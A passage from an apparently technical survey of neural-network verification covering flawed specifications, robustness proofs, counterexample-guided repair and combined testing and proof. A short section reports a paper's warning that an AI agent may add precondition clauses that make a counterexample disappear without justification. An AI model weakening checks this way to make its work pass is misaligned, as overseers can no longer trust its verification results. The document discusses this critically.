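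The same precondition is also too wide in one respect, because it lets each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values that pixel takes during the movement. The camera's position determines all the pixels together, so the precondition includes many images that the camera could never take. These extra images don't weaken a proof, but a counterexample might be one of them.

A wide precondition usually leads to such false alarms. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a model of city traffic that allows too many behaviours is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely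 inputs. They would replace "for every input" with a limit on the probability of failure. Checking that limit requires knowing how likely each input is. They suggest estimating this from the available data, so the estimate becomes another part of the specification that could be wrong.

Widening the range of allowed inputs even slightly can change the answer. To allow for rounding errors, earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by less than a fixed tolerance. For the two sensors, y ≤ 1 is true if both readings lie between 0 and 1. If each reading may fall outside that range by 0.0001, then readings of 1.0001 and −0.0001 give a score of 1.0002, so the claim is false. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a proof and a counterexample that contradicted it could both have counted as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to satisfy the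 precondition exactly.

### Postconditions that ask for too little or the wrong thing

The competition's object-detection benchmark has a weak postcondition. The network divides an image into a 13 by 13 grid and proposes five boxes in each cell, 845 in all. The property holds if at least one box identifies the same object with enough confidence after a small change to the image. The property doesn't constrain the other 844 boxes, so a network could satisfy it while also reporting several pedestrians who weren't there.

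In another benchmark, one network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. If the two networks share a mistake, the picture can show the car at the wrong distance and the verifier will still prove the property.

A verifier will also prove a property that serves no purpose. The two-level lattice benchmark, created to supply test problems for verifiers, assigns each network a random number and a random requirement that the output lie above or below it. α,β-CROWN decided all 32 properties.

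Benchmark creators set some thresholds according to how hard they want the problem to be. In the power-grid benchmark, a network predicts how to run a grid, and the property limits how far the prediction may violate the grid's physical constraints when demand changes. The creators adjusted this limit, and the size of the changes in demand, according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. This makes sense for a competition, but a grid operator would have to base the limit on what the equipment can withstand.

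Local robustness is a weak requirement if the aim is for a network to classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four photo classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes. They used an image generator to make 1,008 images, each of which two of the classifiers labelled differently with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

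Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to divide it from another. The majority view of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be close to 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers divided by an image agrees with the person's choice. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Because the images were designed to divide robust classifiers, the gap on ordinary photographs could be much smaller. But a robustness test or proof around ordinary photographs would not reveal the gap found here, because images like these lie outside its precondition.

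A postcondition can also forbid behaviour that people would accept, as in the sensor example. This may have happened with ACAS Xu, where Reluplex refuted one property 35 times and the networks' behaviour later turned out to be acceptable.

### When the right answer changes inside the region

Local robustness is a correct specification only if changes within the permitted distance never alter what an image shows. Otherwise, the property requires a wrong answer. Suppose image c shows a 3 and image x, within the permitted distance of c, shows an 8. A network that is robust around c must give both the same class, so a proof of its robustness guarantees that it misclassifies at least one of them.

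Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call an image an *invariance-based* adversarial example if it has been altered so that its true label changes but the network's prediction doesn't. In an ordinary adversarial example, only the prediction changes. They attacked classifiers with state-of-the-art robustness and found invariance-based examples within the permitted distance. Classifiers trained for robustness were more vulnerable to these attacks than ordinary ones. Researchers have since made similar images for classifiers whose robustness had been proved.

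How often this happens depends on the size of the region. It should be rare on MNIST at a distance of 0.05, since Geng and colleagues found that even the two most similar images in a class were much further apart than that. Researchers commonly test CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, a change they have assumed people would not notice. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best classifier was right on 74% of test images after a standard set of attacks. They showed people attacked images that had fooled it, and estimated from the answers that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original labels. One attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people.

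If that estimate is right, about 10 of the classifier's 26 percentage points of failures come from the specification. Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted how accuracy would grow with larger classifiers and more training data, and found that it would level off near 90%, about human performance. Their human study was small, though, and included only images that the classifier had misclassified under the specification, so it could not detect images that the test wrongly passes because the classifier kept the old answer after the right answer had changed.

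In an example from *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), a change of at most 8/255 per pixel turned a picture of a house into one that both the classifier and a lecture audience called a road. The usual rule counts this as a successful attack. The audience chose from a short list of classes, which makes agreement more likely, so the example only suggests that the rule was wrong here.

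In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust classifiers to design small image changes that could strongly and precisely alter the category people saw, but changes designed with ordinary classifiers did not have this effect. They mainly measured the size of a change by combining all the pixel differences instead of taking the largest one, and they did not claim that a small change could do this to every image.

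These results also matter for proofs. In Kaulen's experiments, α,β-CROWN certified about 35% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 8/255. Some of the certified regions around those images may contain images that people would label differently, and a verifier can complete the proof without anyone seeing them.

### Do proofs hide these errors better than tests do?

An overly lax specification is easier to notice with tests than with a proof, as long as somebody looks at the tests. For the network that always returns 0 and the requirement y ≤ 1, the verifier reports that the property holds and returns no input to examine. A test on (0.7, 0.4) also passes, but it leaves a record of the readings and the score, and anyone who reads it can see that 0 is wrong. Researchers discovered the problem with pixel distance in a similar way, when they showed attacked images to people.

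Often, though, nobody looks at a test's individual results. In the usual comparisons of robust classifiers, a program checks each prediction against the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that this makes classifiers seem further from human performance than they are. If an attack makes a house look like a road, the test wrongly fails a classifier that answers "road" and wrongly passes one that answers "house". The wrong pass, like a proof, gives no sign that the specification is wrong. The same can happen when a program grades a language model's answers.

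When a specification is too strict, a verifier can expose the mistake more reliably than testing. One hundred random tests have a 37% chance of missing every violation of y ≤ 0.9, leaving the engineer no reason to reconsider the requirement. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds a violation and returns it for the engineer to judge. More than a third of α,β-CROWN's decisions in the 2026 competition were refutations, so verifiers also supply many concrete cases.

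A concrete case helps only if a person can interpret it. In safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, each precondition is built from rewordings of a sentence that should keep its meaning. Each rewording is converted into a list of 30 numbers, and the precondition is the smallest box containing all the lists. A counterexample is a point in that box and may not correspond to any sentence, in which case a person has no text to read to judge whether the classifier made a real mistake.

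Writing a formal property also forces people to be precise about their assumptions. A tester can report that a classifier tolerates small camera movements without saying how small. The MetaRoom property had to specify a distance, and because that distance was published, anyone can work out how little it covers. The property file alone would not help much, since it contains only limits on 5,376 pixel values and doesn't mention a camera. Readers can check the assumptions only if somebody records where the limits came from.

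An engineer can also try a formal property on a network that is obviously bad. If the verifier proves y ≤ 1 for a network that always returns 0, the postcondition is too weak to rule that network out. Testers can do the same with their oracles, but a proof covers every input in the precondition at once. This check can't reveal a missing part of the precondition. Inputs recorded in real use are more helpful for that, because they don't depend on what whoever wrote the property thought to include.

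### From the network to the whole system

A network can satisfy a sensible property and still be part of an unsafe machine. Suppose a verifier has proved that a car's vision network reports every obstacle within 20 m. The car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop, even if it brakes immediately. If the network first reports a stationary obstacle at 20 m, the car will hit it at about 9 m/s. The proof is correct, but the property does not account for the car's speed or brakes.

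A network that confuses vans with lorries may do no harm if the car brakes for both. Seshia and colleagues therefore question whether attacks on a network are relevant when their effect on the whole system is unknown.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry conclude that engineers should specify the whole system, or at least a part they can describe precisely, instead of the perceptual task, as in the minimum-distance requirement for automatic braking. They still think a specification of the network is useful for testing it, but that an approximate one, inferred from examples of the network's behaviour, could be enough.

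Such a requirement is easier to write but harder to prove, because a verifier needs a model of everything that affects the distance. They acknowledge that for rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables. The proof does not cover any dangerous manoeuvre that the model leaves out, and if the model allows manoeuvres that no driver would make, the verifier reports accidents that would never happen. A precondition that describes a set of images can be wrong in the same two ways.

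As a remedy, they propose identifying assumptions about the surroundings that are enough to guarantee the requirement, and having the car check them as it drives. The guarantee then depends on those assumptions, but the car can detect when one fails and warn the driver. As of 2017, they had found such assumptions only in simple cases. They also count searching for violations in simulation as verification, although a search that finds none proves nothing.

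The 2026 competition included some proofs about controlled systems, but all relied on strong simplifications. One benchmark covers nine control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the system's whole state. Each task comes with a network that marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that these states satisfy the safety constraint and that the system never leaves them. The tasks involve no camera, and the networks have only a few thousand parameters.

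Another benchmark concerns the stability of a small drone that moves in two dimensions. To make verification easier, the benchmark's creators replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. In a third, a generative network replaces the camera on a taxiing aircraft. It produces images from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the surroundings. The proofs therefore apply to the approximate drone and to the images the generator can produce. To find out how well these match the real drone and camera, engineers have to compare them with measurements, which is a form of testing.

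## How can counterexamples from testing sharpen a formal property?

A counterexample shows that a network and its specification disagree. A person who looks at it can often tell which of the two is wrong, and may then be able to write a better property than anyone could have before the test.

### The argument in steps

1. People often recognise a wrong output more easily than they can state the rule it breaks.
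2. A surprising input therefore gives an expert a definite question: is this output acceptable for this input?
3. The answer indicates what to change. If the output is unacceptable, the network is wrong. If the input lies outside what the network is for, the precondition is too wide. If both are fine, the postcondition is wrong.
4. A verifier then checks the revised property over a whole region. It may prove the property, or it may return another input and so another question.

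The steps have all been published, but in different works. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) rely on the first step in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They consider it practically impossible to write "the road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on pixels, but they assume that a person can say whether any given image shows such a road. Liu and Liu (2021) use the second step in *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction*. A verifier finds the inputs that most confuse a network, and an expert labels them. The other works below cover the third and fourth steps, though each usually changes only one thing.

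The general method closest to the full loop above is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, which Seshia and colleagues discussed in 2017. A learning program proposes a component, a second program searches for inputs on which the component violates its specification, and the learner uses those inputs to propose a better component. The specification stays fixed. The full loop, in which an expert can also correct the specification of a neural network, is a reconstruction from these separate pieces.

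The first step works better for some tasks than for others. Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems*, a 2017 blog post, points out that a driving problem may have no single right answer, since a car can sometimes turn either left or right. When two driving networks disagree, someone may have to review each case.

Counterexamples can show that a property is too strict, but not that it is too lax, because an input on which the property holds is not a counterexample.

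*AutoSpec* (2026) revises safety rules for AI agents by replaying records of agents' actions, each labelled safe or unsafe, through the current rules. It broadens a rule when the rules miss an unsafe record and narrows one when they flag a safe record. It can detect the misses because the labels don't come from the rules. A verifier checks a network only against the formal property, so finding incorrect behaviour that the property allows requires tests that judge correctness some other way.

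### Three answers about the two sensors

In the two-sensor network, the counterexample (1, 0) produces a score of 1, which violates the requirement y ≤ 0.9. The engineer can ask an expert whether that score is acceptable. The table gives three possible answers.

| The expert's answer | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that differ by more than 0.5 come from a broken sensor, and another system deals with those | Precondition | The score must be at most 0.9 if the readings differ by at most 0.5 |
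| The score exists to report broken sensors, so 1 is correct | Postcondition | The score must be within 0.01 of the true difference |
| A later component accepts no score above 0.9 | Network | The second layer multiplies both values by 0.9 before adding them |

In the first case, the engineer adds the precondition |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.5. This removes two triangles with sides of length 0.5, or 25% of the input square. The input of each hidden unit now lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and linear bounds are enough for a proof:

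y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 0.5) / 2 + (x2 − x1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5

The bound is well below 0.9, so the engineer could also lower the limit on the score to 0.5 without changing the network.

In the second case, y ≤ 0.9 was wrong. The engineer replaces it with:

for all x1, x2 in [0, 1]: |y − |x1 − x2|| ≤ 0.01

The network satisfies the new requirement with no error. A useless network that always returns 0 satisfied the old requirement but violates the new one, for example at (0.7, 0.4). Raising the limit to y ≤ 1 would also have removed the counterexample, but the useless network would still have passed.

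In the third case, the requirement was right and the network has to change. With the new weights, y = 0.9p + 0.9q, where p and q are the outputs of the hidden units, so the highest possible score falls from 1 to 0.9. Capping the score at 0.9 would also satisfy the requirement, but it would give every difference from 0.9 to 1 the same score. The new weights keep those differences distinguishable but change every score except 0. The requirement doesn't determine which is better, so the engineer has to ask the expert whether the later component needs exact differences or only their order.

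The same counterexample is compatible with all three changes. Choosing the right one requires knowing what the sensors and the score are for, which neither the network nor the verifier's result can show.

### Exclusions that make a property true and useless

Narrowing the precondition is the easiest repair to abuse. The precondition x1 = x2 also removes the counterexample, and it makes the property easy to prove because the score is 0 whenever the readings are equal. But it covers only the diagonal of the input square, which has no area, and two real sensors will rarely agree exactly. Even a faulty version of the network that multiplies the second hidden unit's output by 5 would satisfy the property, because both hidden units output 0 on the diagonal. A contradictory precondition, such as x1 ≤ 0.2 and x1 ≥ 0.8, is even worse, because no input satisfies it and so every network has the property.

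An engineer can check for such empty properties by using the verifier to search for an input that satisfies the precondition, trying the property on deliberately broken networks, or counting how many recorded readings the precondition covers. The precondition x1 = x2 passes only the first of these checks.

*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) deals with the same problem in ordinary software. An AI agent may add a clause to a function's precondition to exclude a counterexample that cannot occur in practice. The paper warns that the counterexample's disappearance alone is not evidence that the clause is justified. It counts the clause as justified only if no observed caller reaches the function in a state that the clause rules out. The tool then checks the function again, and each new counterexample is judged separately.

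For the two sensors, the equivalent is to search the recorded readings for pairs that differ by more than 0.5. If two working sensors ever produced such a pair, the exclusion is not justified. Finding no such pair is weaker evidence than the check in software, because a programmer can often list every place that calls a function, but nobody can list every reading the sensors will produce in the future.

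The precondition |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.9 is harder to recognise as a mistake, because it removes exactly the inputs that violate the requirement, and these make up only 1% of the square. But 0.9 comes from looking at where the network failed. An engineer who keeps excluding failures will eventually arrive at a true property, and it will be fitted to the network much as a network can overfit its training data. If the limit of 0.5 comes from the sensors' data sheet, it would be the same for any network. So it helps to record which input prompted each exclusion, the reason for it, and who accepted that reason. A reviewer can then check whether the reason would still apply to a different network.

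Seshia and colleagues ideally want the weakest assumptions about a system's surroundings that still guarantee the requirement, which here would be the fitted precondition, |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.9. But in their proposal the system monitors its assumptions while it runs, so an excluded input triggers a response instead of dropping out of the analysis. They will accept a stronger assumption if it is easier to check or to explain to a human operator. They also describe a design in which a simple, formally verified module backs up a complex one that may fail.

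Monitoring is not always a convincing answer. For the two sensors, the monitor would compute |x1 − x2| and raise an alarm if the result exceeded 0.5. The network performs the same calculation, so the engineer might reasonably question whether the network is needed.

### A precondition learned from labelled images

Cheng and colleagues revised the precondition for a driving network developed by Audi. The network, a standby for the main system, reads camera images and computes the next point the car should aim for, and its direction. One desired property was that the network should never suggest steering far left when the road bends right.

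They report what happens if the precondition lets every pixel take any value. The verifier always finds counterexamples, such as images without any texture, and experts reject them because no camera would take such a picture. They therefore replaced this precondition with one based on real images:

1. People label the training images according to whether the road bends strongly to the right.
2. A second network, the *characterizer*, learns to predict this label from the values in one of the driving network's last layers. It must be right on every training image.
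3. A program records the range of each of those values over the training images. If a unit's values are 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.6, for instance, the range is −0.1 to 0.6.
4. The verifier looks for values within these ranges that make the characterizer answer "yes" and the driving network steer far to the left.

The verifier doesn't have to process pixels or the earlier layers, so the method can work on a network that would otherwise be far too large. When the ranges alone allowed too many unrealistic combinations, Cheng and colleagues also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring units.

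The images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany and varied in weather and lane. Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering to the far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead there, and they suspected that the network itself was the main reason.

The proof doesn't cover an image that produces internal values outside the recorded ranges, so a monitor has to check every new image and raise a warning when one does. Cheng and colleagues think the monitor is useful even without a proof, because unusual values may mean that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left the conditions it was designed for. They don't report how often it would raise a warning on new images. If it raised warnings constantly on a different motorway, the proof would rarely apply there.

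The proof also depends on the characterizer. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer answers "no". Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. The share of bends that the characterizer misses would be a more useful figure, because 1 − γ can be high even when that share is large. Suppose 5% of images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses one in five of them. Then γ is 1% and 1 − γ is 99%, although the proof leaves out 20% of the bends. If the characterizer always answered "no", the property would be empty, but 1 − γ would still be 95%.

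The characterizer could not learn some preconditions. When Cheng and colleagues tried to use it to identify images with traffic in an adjacent lane, it did little better than chance. They suggest that by its last layers, the driving network has discarded information it doesn't need for its output. So an expert may find it easy to sort the images even when the values available to the verifier no longer contain the information needed to tell them apart.

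*Prophecy* (2025) also derives preconditions from a network's internal values. It treats counterexamples from failed proofs as potential adversarial examples, and so as possible faults in the network. The textureless images show why someone should look at a counterexample before concluding that the network is at fault.

### Asking an expert to label counterexamples

Liu and Liu trained networks to predict what a person working beside a robot will do next. Local robustness is a doubtful requirement for these networks, because a small change in a wrist's path can turn a reaching movement into an assembling one. In the slides *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, Liu (2023) asks whether such a network should be robust around every recorded movement.

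Their method, IADA (iterative adversarial data augmentation), repeats these steps during training:

1. Starting from a labelled example, a verifier looks for the nearest input, within a set distance, that gets a different label from the network.
2. If this input is very close to the example, the program gives it the example's label. Otherwise, an expert labels it.
3. If the correct label is the same as the example's, the input is a *true adversary*, and the network is wrong. If the correct label has changed, it is a *false adversary*, and local robustness was the wrong requirement at that point.
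4. Both kinds join the training data with their labels. Later searches also start from the inputs that the expert labelled, while the program discards the automatic labels before the next round because some may be wrong.

In the first experiment, a person assembled objects from LEGO pieces. A network with 32 hidden units used the last 0.3 seconds of both wrists' movements to classify the activity as one of four. Liu and Liu trained it on the person's first two trials and tested it on the third. In the second experiment, a network used camera images to predict whether a person wanted the robot to hand over a tool. The table gives the accuracy at the end of training.

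| Training method | Assembly | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.55% | 86.53% |
| Robust training without an expert | 83.95% | 87.73% |
| IADA | 92.03% | 90.93% |

On the assembly task, IADA beat the final result of ordinary training by 10 percentage points. Ordinary training had peaked at 85.92% after a fifth of the training time and then got worse, so stopping it at its peak would have narrowed the gap to 6 points. On the handover task, IADA beat ordinary training by about 4 points.

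Liu reproduces results from an earlier version of the assembly experiment that suggest what the expert contributes. In that version, a comparison method trained the network on adversarial examples without asking anyone whether the correct label had changed. The network's accuracy peaked at 84.06% and then fell to 58.52%. The accompanying text attributes the drop to wrong labels, which came from enforcing local robustness where the correct answer changes.

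IADA uses the expert's answers to revise the training data and retrain the network. The answers could also be used to correct the property, which IADA leaves unchanged. Suppose the property requires robustness within 0.05 of a recorded movement, and the expert finds a false adversary at a distance of 0.03. The property is then wrong for that movement, and the required robustness distance must be below 0.03. A verifier could try to prove the corrected property for the retrained network.

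The corrected distance might still be too large, because the verifier finds only inputs where the network changes its answer. If the correct answer changes at a distance of 0.02 in some other direction but the network's answer doesn't, the search will never show that input to the expert.

The main practical objection to IADA is the expert time it requires. Liu and Liu acknowledge that it needs significantly more training time and human effort than the other methods. In the assembly experiment, each round could search for adversaries near up to 5,000 examples, and any adversary more than 0.01 away from its starting example went to the expert. A higher threshold saves the expert work but lets in more wrong labels. The method also assumes that the expert is always right.

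### Looking for failures that affect the whole car

An expert's time is better used if the search focuses on mistakes that have consequences. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) searched for such mistakes in a simulated car with automatic braking. The property is the minimum-distance requirement, for example 5 m.

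The search can't simply go through the possible images, since there are 256^1,800,000 colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels. It starts with two imaginary image classifiers instead:

1. Simulate the car with a classifier that is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car satisfies the property.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the situations that are safe with the first and unsafe with the second. In this *region of uncertainty*, the outcome depends on the real classifier.
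4. Generate pictures of obstacles for this region, and find the ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Simulate the complete car with those mistakes. If it comes too close to the obstacle, this is a counterexample for the whole system. If not, update the region and continue.

The car in the earlier example needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it must start braking at least 30 m before a stationary obstacle to stay 5 m away from it. If the obstacle first comes into view at 20 m, the car breaks the requirement even with a perfect classifier. An obstacle that comes into view at 60 m falls in the region of uncertainty, because the car has 30 m, or 1.5 seconds, to spare before it must brake. The classifier makes a mistake if it misses this obstacle for one second, but the car still keeps its distance. If the classifier misses it for two seconds, the car gets too close.

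Dreossi and colleagues revise the region they search but keep the distance requirement fixed. The calculation above also suggests a property for the classifier: when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the classifier must recognise a stationary obstacle by the time the car is 30 m away. Such a property would go beyond the search constraints that Seshia and colleagues describe.

To try out the fourth step, Dreossi and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a car on a desert road, varying only the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested two photo classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on these pictures. Inception-v3 missed fewer cars. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, which suggested that it had been trained on too few such pictures. Inception-v3 failed on a picture of a car close to the camera and towards the left, although it classified the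 most similar pictures correctly.

Failures described by three meaningful numbers are easier to generalise than failures described by lists of pixels. An engineer could use AlexNet's mistakes to write a property about all cars near the middle of the road, and then collect more pictures of such cars. Inception-v3's failure is isolated, so an engineer could not generalise from it in the same way.

Dreossi and colleagues also fitted a simpler function to each classifier's answers, to map where it fails. On 300 other pictures, these functions disagreed with AlexNet 8.67% of the time and with Inception-v3 17.33%. They can help direct a search for failures, but they disagree with the classifiers too often to make good preconditions for a formal property.

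A search can find faults only in the scenes it can generate. A search limited to a desert road with one car won't reveal that a classifier misses pedestrians. Foretellix raises the same objection to neuron coverage, arguing that tests can reach 100% coverage on a very buggy system if nobody thought of driving on the left.

A partial remedy is to test the revised property on new scenarios, such as different roads or scenes designed by people who haven't seen the earlier counterexamples. Developers hold back test data for the same reason. If experts find many wrong passes or false alarms in the new scenarios, the revision was probably tailored too closely to the old ones.

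### Keeping the property and repairing the network

If the property is right, a counterexample is a reason to change the network. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, automated this kind of repair. Their tool turns the property into a number that is negative exactly when an input violates it. For the requirement y ≤ 0.9, this number is 0.9 − y, which reaches its minimum of −0.1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The tool then works as follows:

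1. Search for the input with the lowest number, which is the worst violation.
2. Retrain the network with a penalty for this violation, added to the usual training objective. If the violation remains after training, double the penalty and train again.
3. Search for another violation, and return to the second step if there is one.
4. When the search finds nothing, run a verifier. If it returns a counterexample, continue the repair.

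The search is fast but can miss violations, so the guarantee comes from the verifier, which the tool typically runs only once.

| Task | Cases | Repaired and proved | Median accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 36 | 28 | 99.5% |
| MNIST | 100 | 100 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 88 | 69.6% |

Each MNIST and CIFAR-10 case was a local robustness property around one image, with a permitted change of 0.03. The MNIST network was 97.8% accurate before repair. Its median accuracy fell to 96.0% when the tool repaired one image at a time and to 93.1% when it repaired ten at once. Repairing thousands of images this way would probably reduce accuracy much further. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose from 58.6%, perhaps because the network benefited from further training.

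Bauer-Marquart and colleagues had no access to the ACAS Xu training data, so they measured accuracy as agreement with the original network on randomly chosen inputs. An earlier tool, nRepair, repaired one more network than theirs did, but its repaired networks agreed with the originals only 87.6% of the time.

Of the 36 ACAS Xu cases, 33 involved the property about a distant, slow intruder, including all 28 successful repairs. The networks' behaviour on that property had turned out to be acceptable, so the experiment shows that the repair method works, but it is doubtful whether the repairs made the networks any safer. SpecRepair has no step at which an expert can look at a counterexample and reject the property.

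*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) also takes the property as given. It defines a successful repair as one that brings a measure of the violation below a chosen threshold without reducing accuracy by more than a set amount. Meeting this condition is weaker than proving the property, because some violations can remain.

### Revising the property automatically, and when to stop

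*Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications* (2025) uses counterexamples to revise the property itself, though it does this for systems described in propositional logic (the logic of true-or-false variables), not for neural networks. The user supplies a desired property and a weaker *critical* property, which is the minimum the system must satisfy. If the system violates the desired property, a solver finds a counterexample and the program adds it to the property as an exception. The program repeats this until the system satisfies the weakened property. The critical property keeps the program from weakening the desired property so much that any system would satisfy it.

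For the two sensors, the desired property could be y ≤ 0.9 and the critical one y ≤ 1. The first counterexample, (1, 0), would turn the requirement into "y ≤ 0.9 unless the readings are exactly 1 and 0". The next counterexample might be (1, 0.01), with a score of 0.99, and then (1, 0.02). Excluding counterexamples one at a time must end when the inputs are n true-or-false variables, because there are at most 2^n cases, but here it would never end, because there are infinitely many pairs of readings between 0 and 1. The expert therefore has to use knowledge of the sensors to generalise from a point to a region, for example to all readings that differ by more than 0.5, and can get this wrong.

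Repairing a network may not end, since retraining can remove one violation and create another. SpecRepair stops after a fixed number of repair steps, and six of its ACAS Xu cases exceeded the three-hour limit. Dreossi and colleagues let their search run until it finds a counterexample or runs out of resources, and they don't expect to prove such a system correct. An engineer who stops early has no proof, but every input that an expert has judged can serve as a labelled test for the next version of the network.

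## How are testing and proof combined, and who checks the verifier?

SpecRepair searches for violations until it finds no more, and only then runs a verifier. Most verifiers also test before they attempt a proof. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a paper on testing verifiers, explains that they often attack the network first because a proof attempt takes much more computation. If the attack finds a counterexample, the property is false and the tool can stop.

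### Attack first, then prove

The usual attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). For the two sensors and the requirement y ≤ 0.9, it could go like this:

1. Start at a random pair of readings, such as (0.6, 0.2). The score is 0.4.
2. Compute how a small change in each reading would affect the score. Here, raising x1 or lowering x2 increases it.
3. Move both readings by a fixed step in the helpful direction. With a step of 0.1, the new pair is (0.7, 0.1), and the score is 0.6.
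4. If a reading leaves its range, move it back to the nearest allowed value. Then return to the second step.

The next pairs are (0.8, 0), (0.9, 0) and (1, 0), and the last is a counterexample. The attack took four steps, while 100 random tests have a 37% chance of finding no violation.

A search that follows slopes can also get stuck. At (0.5, 0.5), both hidden units receive an input of 0. Common software treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, so the attack has no direction to follow. Testers therefore restart it from many random points. To find images to exclude from the competition's vision transformer benchmark, its creators ran 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each.

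SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, adds only linear bounds to this attack, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones. Its overall totals understate how well this works, because it obtained results on only 16 of the 24 benchmarks, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, did so on all 24. The table repeats the comparison for those 16 benchmarks, using the figures that Ladner and colleagues report for each.

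| Benchmarks | Result | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | Counterexamples | 1,007 | 1,182 | 85% |
| All 24 | Proofs | 544 | 1,982 | 27% |
| The 16 | Counterexamples | 1,007 | 1,087 | 93% |
| The 16 | Proofs | 544 | 1,607 | 34% |

Under the same conditions, a simple attack finds nearly all the counterexamples that the best verifier finds, but simple bounds prove only a third of the properties that the verifier proves. On these benchmarks, the more elaborate tools therefore add little for an engineer who only wants to find failures. Their advantage is on properties for which the attack finds no counterexample.

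### A faster search for proofs

When the attack fails, most leading tools turn to branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BMiner, a method that speeds up this stage.

For each case, a verifier computes a *margin*, a lower bound on the amount by which the output satisfies the postcondition. A positive margin proves the case. In the two-sensor example, the requirement is y ≤ 1.2. Interval bounds give y ≤ 2, so the margin is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. After one split on the first hidden unit, they give y ≤ 1 in both cases, and the margin rises to 0.2.

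In a larger network, the margin may become positive only after many splits, and ordinary branch and bound computes it after each one. Ren and colleagues noticed that the margin rarely falls from one split to the next. On four of their five networks, it never fell in over 97% of the sequences of splits they recorded, and on the fifth it never fell in 72%. Because the margins are nearly in ascending order, the point at which they turn positive, which Ren and colleagues call the *verdict boundary*, can be found more quickly than by computing the margin after every split.

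One version of BMiner computes the margin after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 splits and so on, until it is positive, then searches the last interval by repeated halving. If the margin first becomes positive at 20 splits, this takes 11 calculations instead of 21. Another version extrapolates. If the margin is −10 at the start and −6 after four splits, it has risen by 1 per split, so the program next tries ten splits. Neither shortcut can lead the program to prove a false property, because it must still prove the opposite side of every split.

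Ren and colleagues tested both versions on 500 properties of image classifiers. Compared with α,β-CROWN, the extrapolating version reduced the average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. In the worst case it was 17% slower, because it had extrapolated too far ahead and had to go back. The other version saved only about 4%.

They also included Oliva, which steers branch and bound towards likely counterexamples. These are the totals over all five networks:

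| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |
| BMiner, extrapolating version | 373 | 12 | 385 |

BMiner makes the proof stage faster, but it doesn't replace a dedicated search for failures. A property can't have both a valid counterexample and a correct proof, so Oliva's 44 refutations and α,β-CROWN's 364 proofs concern different properties. Running one tool after the other would have decided at least 408 of the 500 properties, though with twice the 1,000-second time limit per property.

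### What random tests can guarantee

When the attack finds no counterexample and the proof attempt runs out of time, the engineer can still make a statistical claim, provided the tests are independent random samples.

Suppose the network fails on a share p of inputs. Then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If this is below 5%, a clean result would be an unlikely coincidence, so the engineer can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The limit is:

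p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 100 passed tests show that the failure rate is probably below 3%. This is correct for the sensors, whose true rate is 1%. An engineer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to claim a rate below 0.1%.

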